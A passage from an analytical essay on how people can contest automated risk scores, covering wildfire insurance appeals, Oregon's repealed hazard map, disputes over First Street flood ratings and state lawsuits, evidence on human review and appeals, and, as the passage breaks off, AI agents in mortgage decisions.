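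The insurance industry's best argument against California's approach, made by IBHS, is that a single improvement isn't effective by itself because embers can still get in elsewhere. California's regulators considered giving discounts only for combinations of improvements, but they worried that a long list of expensive jobs would discourage people and that requiring several measures could lead to lawsuits. The industry is probably right about the engineering, but the minimum discount is a dollar, so insurers aren't forced to give too large a discount for a single improvement such as new vents.

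Bryan Bernier, the head of an association of independent insurance agents, argued that Colorado needs more effective ways to get protective work done rather than another law, according to The Denver Gazette's *Colorado taking steps to try to limit increases in homeowners insurance* (2025). Legislators had just rejected a bill that would have charged homeowners a fee to fund grants for hail-proof roofs and better fire protection. Bernier has a point, since an appeal based on finished work doesn't help homeowners who can't afford the work.

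Consumer groups mostly want the rules to cover more of how insurers use the models. Consumer Watchdog asked California to bar insurers from using wildfire models to project the losses on which they base their overall rates. Instead, since January 2025, the state has let insurers use catastrophe models to justify overall rate increases, in return for covering more homes in areas where insurance is hard to get. Homeowners can appeal their own scores, but an appeal won't undo an overall increase that a catastrophe model helped justify.

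United Policyholders' *UP Comments on Proposed Regs re Mitigation credits and discounts* (2026) supported Colorado's plan to have insurers document their models, because the regulator could then check whether the models give credit for completed mitigation work. Local officials had complained for some time about the lack of information, including Eric Lovgren, who manages fire prevention work for Eagle County. He told the Post Independent that there was "no transparency" in how the industry determines wildfire risk. County residents should learn more about their own scores from the new notices, but Lovgren still won't be able to inspect the models.

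There don't seem to be any published figures on how many people in either state appeal, or how many of them win. The appeal provisions don't require insurers to report totals, and insurers send denied appeals to the regulator only on request. Regulators could therefore read many failed appeals and still not know the success rate. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25-1182* (2025) predicted more complaints but expected the extra work for the state to be minimal. Counting complaints would be a poor substitute for counting appeals, because people whose insurer corrects the score have no reason to complain.

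## Disputing hazard maps and published property ratings

Many property scores come from organisations that have no dealings with the owner, unlike the wildfire scores that homeowners appeal with their own insurer. A state agency may class a lot as a fire hazard, or a modelling firm may publish a flood rating that appears next to the asking price. The owner hasn't applied for anything, so they have no refusal to contest and usually aren't told that the score exists.

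A hazard map or published rating can cost a property's owner money. If a state ties its building code to a hazard map, people in the highest hazard class may have to build with fire-resistant materials. A rating on a property website has no legal force, but buyers who see a flood score of 9 out of 10 may offer less or decide not to visit.

It is less certain that private ratings affect lending. *How is my Flood Factor calculated?*, from the modelling firm First Street, points out that the flood insurance lenders must require depends on FEMA's maps, not private ratings. First Street lists Bank of America and Fannie Mae as clients, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* in a 2026 lawsuit against the firm, but that doesn't show that either uses the scores to decide on loans.

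The effect on sales is hard to measure too. The property website Zillow found that 52% of homes with a high flood risk sold, compared with 71% of those with a low risk. In its complaint, Nebraska presents this gap as harm done by the scores, but it also quotes Zillow's finding that the gap goes back to at least 2018, two years before First Street's first major report. Some buyers were presumably avoiding actual floods or expensive insurance. The gap has widened since, and the scores may be part of the reason.

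### Oregon's wildfire map

After fires destroyed more than 4,000 homes in Oregon in 2020, the legislature passed Senate Bill 762, which required the Department of Forestry to map wildfire risk across the state. Researchers at Oregon State University built the map, using simulated fire seasons to estimate how likely each piece of land was to burn in a given year and how intense the fire would be. They then sorted properties into five classes, from no risk to extreme.

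Owners of property in the top two classes would have had to clear space around their homes and follow a stricter code for new buildings, but only in the wildland-urban interface, the area where buildings meet or mix with flammable vegetation.

The department published the map on 30 June 2022 and withdrew it on 4 August. By then about 2,000 people had raised specific concerns about their classifications, and the state forester conceded that there had been too little time to consult local people. The withdrawal removed the classifications and made the pending appeals moot, so owners who had appealed never learned whether theirs were correct.

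Their complaints varied widely. Farmers objected that the model treated irrigated fields as if they burned like dry ones, a factual claim that researchers can check. Others complained that the map didn't account for the brush they had cleared. This omission was deliberate, because the map described the surrounding landscape and not the condition of each house. Many people were mainly worried about their insurance. The state's insurance regulator found that insurers weren't using the map, and a 2023 law barred them from doing so.

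Another 2023 law, Senate Bill 80, renamed the map a hazard map and reduced the five classes to three. The new name was more accurate, because hazard is how likely a place is to burn and how fiercely, while risk also depends on what stands there and how easily it catches fire. The researchers also improved the model in response to the first round of objections by changing how it handled irrigated farmland.

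The second map became official on 7 January 2025. It placed about 106,000 properties, roughly 6% of the total, in both the high hazard class and the wildland-urban interface. Owners had 60 days to appeal either designation, but they had almost no recourse against the hazard class, because clearing brush or replacing a roof would not have changed it.

In February 2025 Governor Tina Kotek paused decisions on appeals while legislators debated the map. On 24 July she signed Senate Bill 83, which repealed both the map and the requirements tied to it. The House had passed the bill 50 to 1. State officials now write model codes that cities and counties can choose to adopt.

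The repeal applied to everyone, whether or not the researchers had classed their land correctly. It did not lower owners' premiums, because insurers had been using their own models all along.

### California's fire hazard zones

California has kept its map and gives individual owners much less say. The state fire agency, CAL FIRE, classes land as a moderate, high or very high fire hazard, based on factors such as vegetation, slope, weather and how far embers travel. As in Oregon, the classes describe the land, so an owner can't lower the class by fireproofing a house. Depending on the class and location, owners may have to clear vegetation, follow a stricter code when they build, and tell buyers about the hazard zone when they sell.

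Owners have no regular procedure for appealing the class of a single property, but people can comment while the state or their city is adopting a map. When the state sent new maps to cities and counties in early 2025, local governments had to invite comments and adopt the zones by ordinance within 120 days. They could move land into a higher class but not a lower one, so a city council could not reduce a property's class even if a resident convinced it with good evidence that the map was too harsh.

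An owner who suspects a plain mapping error can write to CAL FIRE, but the agency doesn't have the duty to answer that an insurer has when someone appeals its wildfire score. Allowing appeals may not be why Oregon lost its map. Oregon imposed a new map and new duties at the same time, while owners in California were used to hazard zones, which the state has had since the 1980s.

### How First Street rates a house

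First Street publishes scores from 1 to 10 for flood, fire, wind, heat and air quality at individual addresses. To score flood risk, it estimates the chance that at least one inch of water will reach the building in the next 30 years, and how deep the water would be. A home gets a 1 if its yearly chance is below 0.2% in every year the firm analyses. A 30-year chance of 26%, equivalent to about 1% a year, means a score of at least 4, while 80% means at least 5 and 99% at least 6.

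These are minimums, and deeper water raises the score. A 99% chance of flooding guarantees at least a 6, but many homes with a lower chance can also score 6 if the water is deeper. In the firm's own example, a home with a 47% chance gets a 6. Nebraska's lawyers seem to have misread the rule. They call a 6 for an Omaha house with a 74% chance of flooding inconsistent because the firm's guide links that score to a 99% chance.

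Other complaints about neighbouring houses are harder to judge. First Street's *Why is my Flood Factor different from my neighbor's?* explains that the score depends on water reaching the building itself, so a house can score higher than the one next door if water would reach it sooner. That is a good answer when the higher-scoring house stands lower, but it doesn't help the owner in Nebraska's complaint who scored 8 while a neighbour at the same or a lower elevation scored 1.

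A property's flood rating may be wrong because First Street has no outline for the building. In that case, the firm measures the risk at the centre of the lot. A house on a rise at the back of a five-acre lot would then get the flood risk of a creek running through the middle. Owners can check for this on the firm's flood map, where a pin should sit on a grey shape that matches the building.

According to First Street, the scores also leave out flood protection that owners install themselves, although they count community projects such as levees. If an owner has spent $50,000 on flood barriers, the house's score can therefore be accurate by the firm's definition and still mislead a buyer about its flood risk.

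### Getting a rating corrected

First Street doesn't normally change a score because an owner disputes it, and people who write in shouldn't expect a personal reply. Its *Disputing Property Scores* makes exceptions for new buildings that aren't yet on the firm's maps, and for owners who can provide a FEMA map amendment letter or base flood elevation. Nebraska's complaint quotes the general rule but not the exceptions.

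It isn't clear how much the exceptions help. First Street says elsewhere that it doesn't use FEMA's zones to calculate the flood score, and in its FAQ it offers only to correct the FEMA zone shown on the page when someone sends a letter. An owner who already has a letter should still send it and ask First Street to recalculate the score.

Owners can also pay for a full report and adjust details such as the building material or the number of storeys. This gives them a more accurate estimate, but buyers still see the old public score. This is hard to defend, because if the firm thinks the owner's details improve the estimate, it could check them and publish the result.

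Public attention has worked better than the firm's own procedure in several cases that the Nebraska Attorney General describes:

- Homeowners in Asheville, North Carolina, had a flood score of 10, although their house stayed dry when Hurricane Helene flooded much of the city. After a local news outlet took an interest, First Street wrote that the house was in an "area of known limitation" of its model and removed the rating.
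- A New Hampshire house scored 9, but the score linked to a report for a different address. The firm corrected the address and lowered the score to 7 after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.
- Another owner found that the firm's map showed a ditch running through the house. First Street agreed to take the property off its site after a complaint to the Better Business Bureau, which publishes consumer complaints.

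The state picked these examples to win a lawsuit. Still, the Asheville letter matters because the firm evidently knew that its model was less reliable there and had shown buyers a score of 10 without telling them.

First Street's best excuse for not reviewing each dispute is cost. It rates more than 24 million US properties as being at risk of flooding. If 1% of those owners disputed their ratings and each dispute took an hour to review, the firm would need about 130 full-time reviewers for a year. Credit reporting agencies handle more disputes than that, but only because the law requires them to, and no similar law covers property ratings.

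### Why Zillow removed the scores

Zillow added First Street's scores to its listings in 2024 and replaced them with a link to the firm's website in late 2025. The change followed objections from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service (CRMLS), a database that estate agents use to share listings. Its chief executive, Art Carter, had seen entire neighbourhoods given a 50% chance of flooding within the year and a 99% chance within five years, including places that hadn't flooded for 40 or 50 years.

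Carter's members earn money when houses sell, so they have a reason to dislike warnings. His argument is still good, and much better than the usual complaint that a single house has never flooded. But he was talking about neighbourhoods in California, and Zillow removed the scores nationwide. Redfin, a competing website, considered the same controversy and kept them.

### The lawsuits by Nebraska and Florida

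Nebraska sued First Street on 27 August 2026, asking the court to stop the firm's allegedly deceptive practices, fine the firm and make it return its profits (Nebraska Attorney General, *Attorney General Hilgers Files Lawsuit Against First Street for Harming Nebraska Homeowners*, 2026). Florida sued the firm on 23 October under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that First Street's home risk scores rest on "faulty risk factors" and made homes sell more slowly and for less (Johnson, *Florida AG sues climate analytics provider First Street over home risk scores*, 2026).

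Uthmeier accuses the firm of promoting fear to advance "a climate activism agenda". Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026) reports that he was running for re-election when he sued and that First Street's new owner, the financial data company MSCI, didn't respond to a request for comment. Before either state sued, First Street's founder, Matthew Eby, told critics, "We stand by our data." Moneywise also quotes him as saying that an accurate national flood map is possible and that several firms have already made one. James Doss-Gollin, a climate risk specialist at Rice University, thinks accurate estimates for every property in even a single city are beyond current knowledge.

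A court may not need to decide how accurate First Street's scores are. Nebraska says it isn't asking for perfect accuracy, and most of its case is about how the firm advertises the scores. One of the state's stronger points concerns the wind model, which First Street's partner Arup called "peer-reviewed" in February 2023. The paper on the model wasn't submitted to a journal until August and was published in November. Dates like these are easy to prove without assessing the model itself.

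The evidence for the claim about secrecy is more mixed. First Street says its full flood methodology is public, while Nebraska objects that the firm keeps some data secret and charges for much of the detail on individual houses. Both can be true, but an owner who doubts a score would find the recorded facts about the house far more useful than the methodology.

A New York couple sued First Street and Zillow over a loss on a home sale. Zillow responded that the risk scores are forecasts, not statements of verifiable fact. That may be a good legal defence, but buyers who see a score listed between the floor area and the school district could easily take it for a fact.

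If the states win, First Street might have to change its advertising or add warnings about uncertainty, but neither change would necessarily correct any scores. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, has concerns about the firm's marketing but worries that such lawsuits could discourage companies from publishing climate risk data at all. She points out that scientific models can disagree without anyone being deceptive.

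### What a dry history can show

Most owners who dispute a flood score start by saying that their house has never flooded. How much this proves depends on the chance of flooding that the model gave.

| Yearly chance of flooding | Chance of 10 dry years | Chance of 30 dry years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | about 1 in a billion |

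The table is based on a constant yearly risk and independent years. Suppose someone thinks a house is equally likely to have a yearly risk of 1% or 0.1%. After 30 dry years, they should lower the probability of the 1% figure from 50% to about 43%. The dry years are only weak evidence against the 1% figure, even though it is ten times the other.

A dry history is much stronger evidence against a very high estimate. One owner in Nebraska's complaint has a 113-year-old house that had never flooded, but First Street gave it an 89% chance of at least three feet of water within five years. If that were right and conditions had been similar over the past decade, the house would have had only about a 1% chance of avoiding such a flood for those ten years. Probably either the estimate is wrong or the owner misread it. Similarly, at a 50% chance of flooding each year, Carter's neighbourhoods would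 have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of staying dry for 40 years.

First Street generally replies that past flooding is a poor guide because the climate is changing and its model includes flooding from rain. This can justify a modest risk score, but not a 50% chance of flooding this year in a place that has stayed dry for the last 40 years, unless somebody has recently removed a levee or blocked a drain.

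Owners also need to check that their evidence concerns the same kind of flooding that the rating covers. An inch of water against an outside wall counts as a flood in the model, but a family might not remember it and would probably not file a claim. A house on a hill can be safe from the river and still flood when rain runs down the slope.

An owner can learn more about a house's flood risk from one extreme storm than from decades of ordinary weather. The Asheville house stayed dry during Helene, although the flood should have reached it if the model's score of 10 was right. But Helene brought only one pattern of rain, and a different storm could be worse for that street.

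### What would count against the model

A 1% yearly flood risk can be tested across thousands of homes, but not on a single one. If 10,000 homes each have a 1% chance of flooding every year, they should flood about 2,000 times in total over 20 years. If good records showed only 1,000, the estimates would look far too high. The homes would have to be spread over many rivers and towns, because one storm can flood a whole neighbourhood, and 20 years with few floods in one valley is weak evidence against the estimates.

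Nebraska cites some evidence of this kind, the comparison of catastrophe models by Dusseau and colleagues, in which First Street's model implied 1.38 times as many flooded properties as federal insurance claims show. Nebraska adds that insured homes are concentrated in risky places, so the true excess may be larger. It doesn't mention that claims also miss small floods that nobody reports, which would make the excess smaller. But small floods cause little damage, so they can't easily explain why First Street's damage estimates were also about twice as high as the claims data suggest.

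Researchers could test how well First Street's scores separate riskier houses from safer ones by checking, after a major flood in a town, whether homes it had scored 8 or 9 flooded much more often than those it had scored 2 or 3. If they didn't, a buyer would gain little from choosing between two houses by their scores.

Some of Nebraska's other evidence is weaker than it looks. In South Sioux City, First Street gives 1,461 properties a major flood risk or worse, while FEMA puts only 91 in its high-risk zones, but a large difference is to be expected because FEMA's zones don't cover the same kinds of flooding. First Street's page for the city also listed coastal flooding as a danger, although the city is about 1,000 miles from the sea, and its page for the town of McCook reported that "34 out of 32" facilities were at risk of wildfire. These errors are a good reason to doubt that anyone checked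 the pages, but they don't show that the flood depths behind a particular score are wrong.

### Owners, buyers and mass objections

Buyers may lose far more from a score that is too low than sellers lose from one that is too high. A buyer who pays full price for a house, skips flood insurance and then gets three feet of water can lose most of their savings. The seller usually knows more about the house and has a financial reason not to mention a wet basement. Taking scores off listings therefore leaves the buyer at a disadvantage.

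More information would serve buyers better than less. CFPB's *Flood Risk and the U.S. Mortgage Market* (2025) uses both FEMA's and First Street's measures to give several views of flood risk, and listings could do the same. They could also show a range, such as 3 to 8, where the firm knows its model is unreliable. Websites could also let homeowners add a statement of dispute, as US consumers can in their credit files, and attach a survey or a photograph taken after a big storm.

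When thousands of people object to a hazard map, their objections can improve it if they identify an error. Oregon's farmers pointed out a mistake the researchers had made about a whole type of land, which led to a better second map. Objections to the cost of a new roof or the effect on house prices may be fair complaints about the policy, but they don't give the researchers anything to correct.

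Objections also come almost entirely from people with high scores. Suppose a firm rates 1,000 homes, giving 100 a high score, 20 of them wrongly, and 900 a low score, 45 of them wrongly. If all 100 owners with high scores complain and the firm withdraws their ratings, it removes 20 mistakes and 80 correct warnings. If it checks each complaint properly, it fixes the 20 mistakes and keeps the 80 correct warnings. Either way, the 45 scores that are too low remain, because those owners have no reason to complain. The firm would have to look for those errors itself, for instance by checking which low-scoring homes flooded in the last big storm.

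## Who reviews a challenge and how well review works

The organisation that produced the score or acted on it is the first to review most challenges. First Street decides whether to correct its own flood ratings, and insurers in California and Colorado judge appeals against their own wildfire scores.

| What the person challenges | First reviewer | Where the person can go next |
|---|---|---|
| A debt in a US credit file | The reporting agency, which asks the company that reported the debt | Court |
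| An automated loan refusal in the EU | The lender | Data protection authority or court |
| A wildfire score in California or Colorado | The insurer | State insurance regulator |
| The claims count behind a federal flood premium | FEMA | FEMA's own Advocate, who can only recommend changes |
| A published flood rating | The modelling firm | Court, but with no specific right to a correction |

The first reviewer already has the file and can fix a simple mistake quickly, but may lose money by admitting one. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites research in which people considered an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker heard it than when someone new did.

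### The parts of a review

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model procedure with six steps: the system makes a decision, and the person learns of it, learns that they can contest it, gets an explanation, files a challenge and receives a review. A failure at any one step can make the whole procedure ineffective, since even a careful review doesn't help a homeowner who never hears about the score.

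The law can spell out these steps or leave them open. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) call a procedure a contestation rule if legislators or regulators fix details such as notice and deadlines in advance. A contestation standard establishes only that people may contest and leaves the rest to whoever applies it. They also separate procedures that give people specific grounds for a challenge from those that provide only a process, which makes four types in all. The table uses some of the procedures they studied and adds credit files and wildfire scores.

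| | Process only | Process with specific grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | California's wildfire appeals | US disputes over credit files and credit card charges |
| Details left open | Article 22 of the GDPR | The EU right to have search engines remove certain results about a person |

A cardholder who disputes a credit card charge can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates, which gives the company a reason to finish. The other procedures could copy this. A homeowner who appeals a wildfire score has to keep paying the premium during the appeal, and the insurer loses no money by taking the full 30 days that both states allow for an answer.

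In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes a more demanding review process. A private company could hear appeals first, but in a unit separate from the people who made the decision. A regulator, tribunal or ombudsman outside the company would hear further appeals, and the company couldn't choose which cases that body takes. Deadlines would be short and public, and silence wouldn't count as a denial. Reviewers would have to answer every substantial point and explain the result in terms of the published rules.

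Reviewers would also have guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model when someone's result depends on it. This would help in disputes like CK's in Vienna, where the credit agency's account of its method didn't match the result. But even an impartial review of the record wouldn't be enough for Yaojun, the vegan with thalassemia, if his file didn't mention his illness. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which is about government systems, recommends letting people present relevant factors that the automated process left out.

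A review also needs a rule for who loses when evidence is missing. Huang and Grote put the burden of proof on the person who contests a score. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* puts it on the organisation that runs the system, which would have to show that the decision was fair and followed the relevant rules. US credit law already comes close to the second approach for debts, because a credit agency must delete what it can't verify.

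The same rule would work badly for probabilities. No insurer can prove that a particular house has a 2% yearly chance of burning rather than 1%, so nearly every appeal would succeed. It seems more sensible to make the insurer prove that the inputs are correct, since it chose and recorded them, and to make the owner prove any fact that the model leaves out.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Laws and guidelines often treat human review as the remedy for a bad automated decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed policy submissions on algorithmic decisions, found that few addressed whether human review suits such decisions. Only a few mentioned that reviewers can be biased, slow and too expensive to use at scale.

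Reviewers may also be bad at spotting the model's errors. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 ETH Zurich students predict other people's maths test results from short personal profiles, with help available from a statistical model or other participants. When the students had to hand over the decision entirely, 66% preferred the model's recommendations to equally accurate human ones. That share rose by 7 percentage points when they could monitor and adjust the result. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to step in when a recommendation was far off, which is when a reviewer would be most useful.

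Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* claims more broadly that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. For example, a lender might refuse 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and have a reviewer look at every case. If the reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong refusals but also 10% of the right ones, that fixes 60 mistakes and creates 90 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 130.

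The same reviewer does much better with appeals, if people with good cases are more likely to file them. Among 100 appeals, 40 of which are justified, the reviewer would fix 24 mistakes and create 6, reducing the number of mistakes from 40 to 22. At these error rates, review reduces mistakes whenever more than one in seven of the original decisions were wrong. This is a good argument for having reviewers concentrate on contested decisions instead of glancing at every one.

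People who appeal can also supply new evidence, whereas the students in Zurich had only a short profile to go on. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggests that extra information helps. A technical fault had made the hotline's software miscalculate some risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

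The two studies differ in too many ways to credit the extra information alone. The hotline staff were experienced and were making first decisions, not hearing appeals. Still, an organisation could test its own reviewers by slipping files with known errors into their queue and counting how many they catch. Without such a test, it can't tell whether a low reversal rate means that the model is good or that the reviewers agree with it by default.

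### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

The right to appeal can make people think better of a process, whether or not it makes decisions more accurate. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 people a story in which a bank refuses a loan to someone called Kim. There were 24 versions. Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday, and either got an explanation or didn't. In some versions the process was fully automated, and in others an employee checked the cases in which the software had low confidence.

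The versions also differed in what Kim could do about the refusal. Some participants read that Kim couldn't appeal. Others read that Kim could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, or could have a different person make a new decision using the original information.

Participants rated the procedure as fairer when Kim could appeal. The option to appeal accounted for about 14% of the variation in their ratings that the other factors didn't explain, which is a large effect for this kind of study. Having an employee check doubtful cases made no detectable difference. Explanations led participants to rate the information Kim received as fairer, but their ratings of the procedure better predicted how fair they found the whole process.

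The two kinds of appeal did about equally well. One offered new evidence and the other a new reviewer, and these could have helped by similar amounts, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the research on same and new decision-makers. An appeal that offered both would be worth testing.

Nobody in the study had actually lost a loan or waited two months for an answer. Even when Kim could appeal, participants could still rate Kim's voice in the process and influence over the outcome poorly. Yurrita and colleagues also mention earlier work by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer. The result for Kim is encouraging, but it may not carry over to people who have been through a real appeal.

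Evidence on human involvement is mixed too. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) asked 223 people about a city that searches for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with software was more able and more benevolent than software alone. Those who thought well of the decision-maker's ability and integrity also tended to consider the process fairer. The human's role may explain why these results differ from those of the loan study, where the employee saw only doubtful cases.

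People may prefer human reviewers for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people expect to influence a human more easily than an algorithm. In its online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. A reviewer who is open to persuasion may be swayed by a confident manner or fluent English as well as by good documentary evidence.

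If the mere option to appeal makes a decision seem fairer, a company can gain acceptance from an appeals process that almost never changes anything. This is a problem for Abiri, who cares mainly about whether people accept an institution's authority. Abiri recognises the danger and wants a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. The register seems more important than the rest of the proposal because it would let outsiders check whether reviews change anything.

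### How many people appeal and how many win

Nobody seems to publish how often people appeal wildfire scores, but US health insurers have to report some of their appeals. Those appeals are about treatments and bills rather than risk scores, so the figures are only a rough guide to how people respond to a refusal.

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older and disabled Americans. In 2023, its insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance, according to a 2025 report by KFF, a health policy research group. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

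Appeals are much rarer in plans sold through HealthCare.gov. KFF found that customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered. One likely reason for the gap is that a Medicare Advantage patient is often still waiting for treatment, and a doctor who wants to provide it can file the appeal. A denied claim usually concerns care the patient has already received, so the patient has a bill and less help with an appeal.

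It is tempting to conclude from the 81.7% that most of the Medicare Advantage refusals were wrong. The figures don't show that. Let $a$ be the share of refusals that people appeal and $w$ the share of appeals that they win. If everyone had appealed, the share of refusals that insurers overturned would have been somewhere between

$$aw \quad \text{and} \quad aw + (1 - a).$$

The lower figure is for the case where everyone who did not challenge would have lost, and the upper figure is for the case where they would all have won. With $a = 0.117$ and $w = 0.817$, the range is 9.6% to 97.9%. It is even wider for the HealthCare.gov plans.

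The true figure for Medicare Advantage is probably well below 81.7%, because doctors have little reason to spend time on appeals they expect to lose. But some people with strong cases don't appeal either. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of social media users whose posts had been removed, of whom 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of those who hadn't appealed said they didn't know how or didn't expect a reply. Those who had appealed complained that the platform told them they could appeal but not how to do it.

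A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. If a doctor's office forgot to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to refuse the claim without the scan and to approve it once the scan arrived. An insurer may also approve an appeal because the claim is too small to be worth disputing.

### What individual appeals miss

Contesting a decision puts the work on the person the mistake has already harmed. If an error adds $60 a year to someone's premium and takes five hours to prove, most people will sensibly ignore it. But if the same error affects 100,000 customers, together they overpay by $6 million a year, and none of them has much reason to contest it.

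People also differ in how well they can contest a decision, as Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, points out. A retired engineer may enjoy checking an insurer's slope measurement, while someone with two jobs and poor English may not open the letter. If only people like the engineer appeal, the procedure makes prices more accurate for those who were already better off and may make prices less equal overall.

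Correcting errors one at a time can help keep a bad model in use. Suppose an insurer records every house in a new development 200 feet from its true location. Ten owners appeal and five employees correct their files, but nobody notices the pattern. The owners most likely to complain to the regulator or a newspaper are now satisfied, while hundreds of their neighbours still have the wrong score.

A collective challenge can address the shared cause of errors. In *Barry v. Lyon*, a Michigan case that Bellovin discusses in *Contestability*, several people who had lost public benefits because of a wrong database match sued together and won. People who sue together over a shared fault need to prove it only once, rather than in each separate appeal. The suit by Louisiana and nine other states against FEMA goes further by challenging the whole pricing method.

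Suing is slow and expensive, but people may be willing to try it. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) found that survey respondents were slightly more likely to say they would turn to legal processes when an algorithm had made a problematic decision than when a human had. However, far more people say they would sue than actually do.

### Ways to reach more people

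Representatives can do some of the work of contesting a score. Doctors already do this in health insurance, and the GDPR lets people have a non-profit organisation complain for them. EU countries can also let such organisations complain without a request from a particular person. In 21 interviews about automated decisions in the public sector, Yurrita et al. (2025) found that people wanted help with contesting decisions and the ability to act both individually and together.

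Representatives who earn money from each challenge can make review worse. American credit repair firms, for example, send duplicate complaints that make it harder for reviewers to find the good ones. Non-profit organisations and publicly funded advisers have less reason to do this, but they can take fewer cases.

Audits don't depend on complaints. A regulator could draw 400 refusals at random and have experts examine each one thoroughly. If they found 40 mistakes, the error rate among all the refusals would be about 10%, give or take 3 percentage points. The regulator would learn far more from this sample than from millions of refusals of which people appeal only some. Auditors could sample approvals the same way to find scores that are too favourable.

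An audit can still miss facts that only the scored person knows, such as Yaojun's blood disorder. Kaminski and Urban therefore want a right to contest in addition to system-wide regulation. Auditors can also use appeals to help decide where to look for mistakes, and can estimate how common those mistakes are.

The easiest improvement may be to look for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds. In the development with the misplaced houses, the first successful appeal would lead the insurer to check the coordinates of every house nearby. This requires reviewers to record why a score was wrong, not only that they changed it. Abiri proposes periodic reviews of recurring problems, which could use these records.

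Some of the corrected scores would rise, so an owner who never complained could face a higher premium because a neighbour did. That would make appeals unpopular locally. An insurer could immediately lower the scores that were too high and raise those that were too low only at the next renewal, after giving the affected owners notice and a chance to appeal. This would cost the insurer some money, which seems fair because it made the mistake.

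Automatic correction works best for errors that a computer can search for, such as shifted coordinates or a debt that a lender reported twice for thousands of borrowers. It won't find other vegans with thalassemia, because the hospital's model doesn't use that diagnosis. But once Yaojun wins his appeal, the hospital could check the medical records of everyone else the model flagged for being vegan for thalassemia, or ask them whether they have it.

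## What contesting decisions by more capable AI would require

Most ways of contesting a score depend on the company being able to look up a few inputs, run the same model again and get the same result. That works for a scorecard, but it works less well for a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text, or for an AI agent, an LLM that also looks things up and carries out several steps on its own.

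### How far lenders and insurers have got

Banks already use AI agents on loan applications, but mostly to prepare the file. TD's agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, which takes 15 hours off a decision, according to *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026). First Internet Bank uses agents for compliance reviews of small business loans. *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a review now takes less than an hour instead of eight to ten.

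In business lending, AI tools score some companies and draft loan memos, often at banks that haven't updated their rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

The surveys are hard to compare because they count different things. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 54% of respondents were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, but that can include older kinds of machine learning. McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* found no bank that had fully deployed generative AI to pull together information for credit decisions, though 27% were piloting it. Computer Weekly cites an estimate that 10% of banks and insurers use AI agents at scale, while 80% of financial firms are still at the idea or pilot stage.

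Insurers are moving cautiously too. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, covers 347 companies in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds of them use generative AI, but most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. The law firm DLA Piper notes that only 84 of the 957 uses in the survey involved agents, 49 of them for dealing with customers. In a survey by the vendor EXL, reported by Carrier Management (2026), 46% of insurers had fully deployed some kind of AI in actuarial work and underwriting, but agents were less established there than in other parts of the business.

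Most people who contest a score in late 2026 are probably still contesting a conventional model, especially for American mortgages. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) looked at 24 million mortgage applications from six large states between 2019 and 2023. Two systems, owned by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, handled between 78% and 90% of the automated credit decisions each year.

An agent that only prepares the file can still cause a refusal. If it misreads a payslip, even a perfect formula will score the wrong income. Han notes that US bank regulators' revised guidance on managing model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI, so banks have less official direction for these systems than for a scorecard.

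### What the system reads

Aisha is the home buyer whose credit file still lists a car loan she has paid off. Suppose her bank replaces its formula with three AI agents. The first reads her credit report, her bank statements and her chat with the bank's assistant, and writes a summary. The second turns the summary into a risk assessment, and the third uses the assessment to approve or refuse her application. Her statements show no payments to the car lender since January, but the summary lists the loan without mentioning this, and the bank refuses her application.

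The old formula could never have noticed the missing payments. The agents could have, and the evidence got lost between them. Han gives a mathematical limit on how much can survive such a chain. Let $C$ be the case, $S_1$ the first agent's output and $Y$ the decision. If each later agent $k$ passes on at most a share $\eta_k$ of the information about the case, then

$$I(C;Y) \leq \Big(\prod_{k \geq 2} \eta_k\Big)\, I(C;S_1),$$

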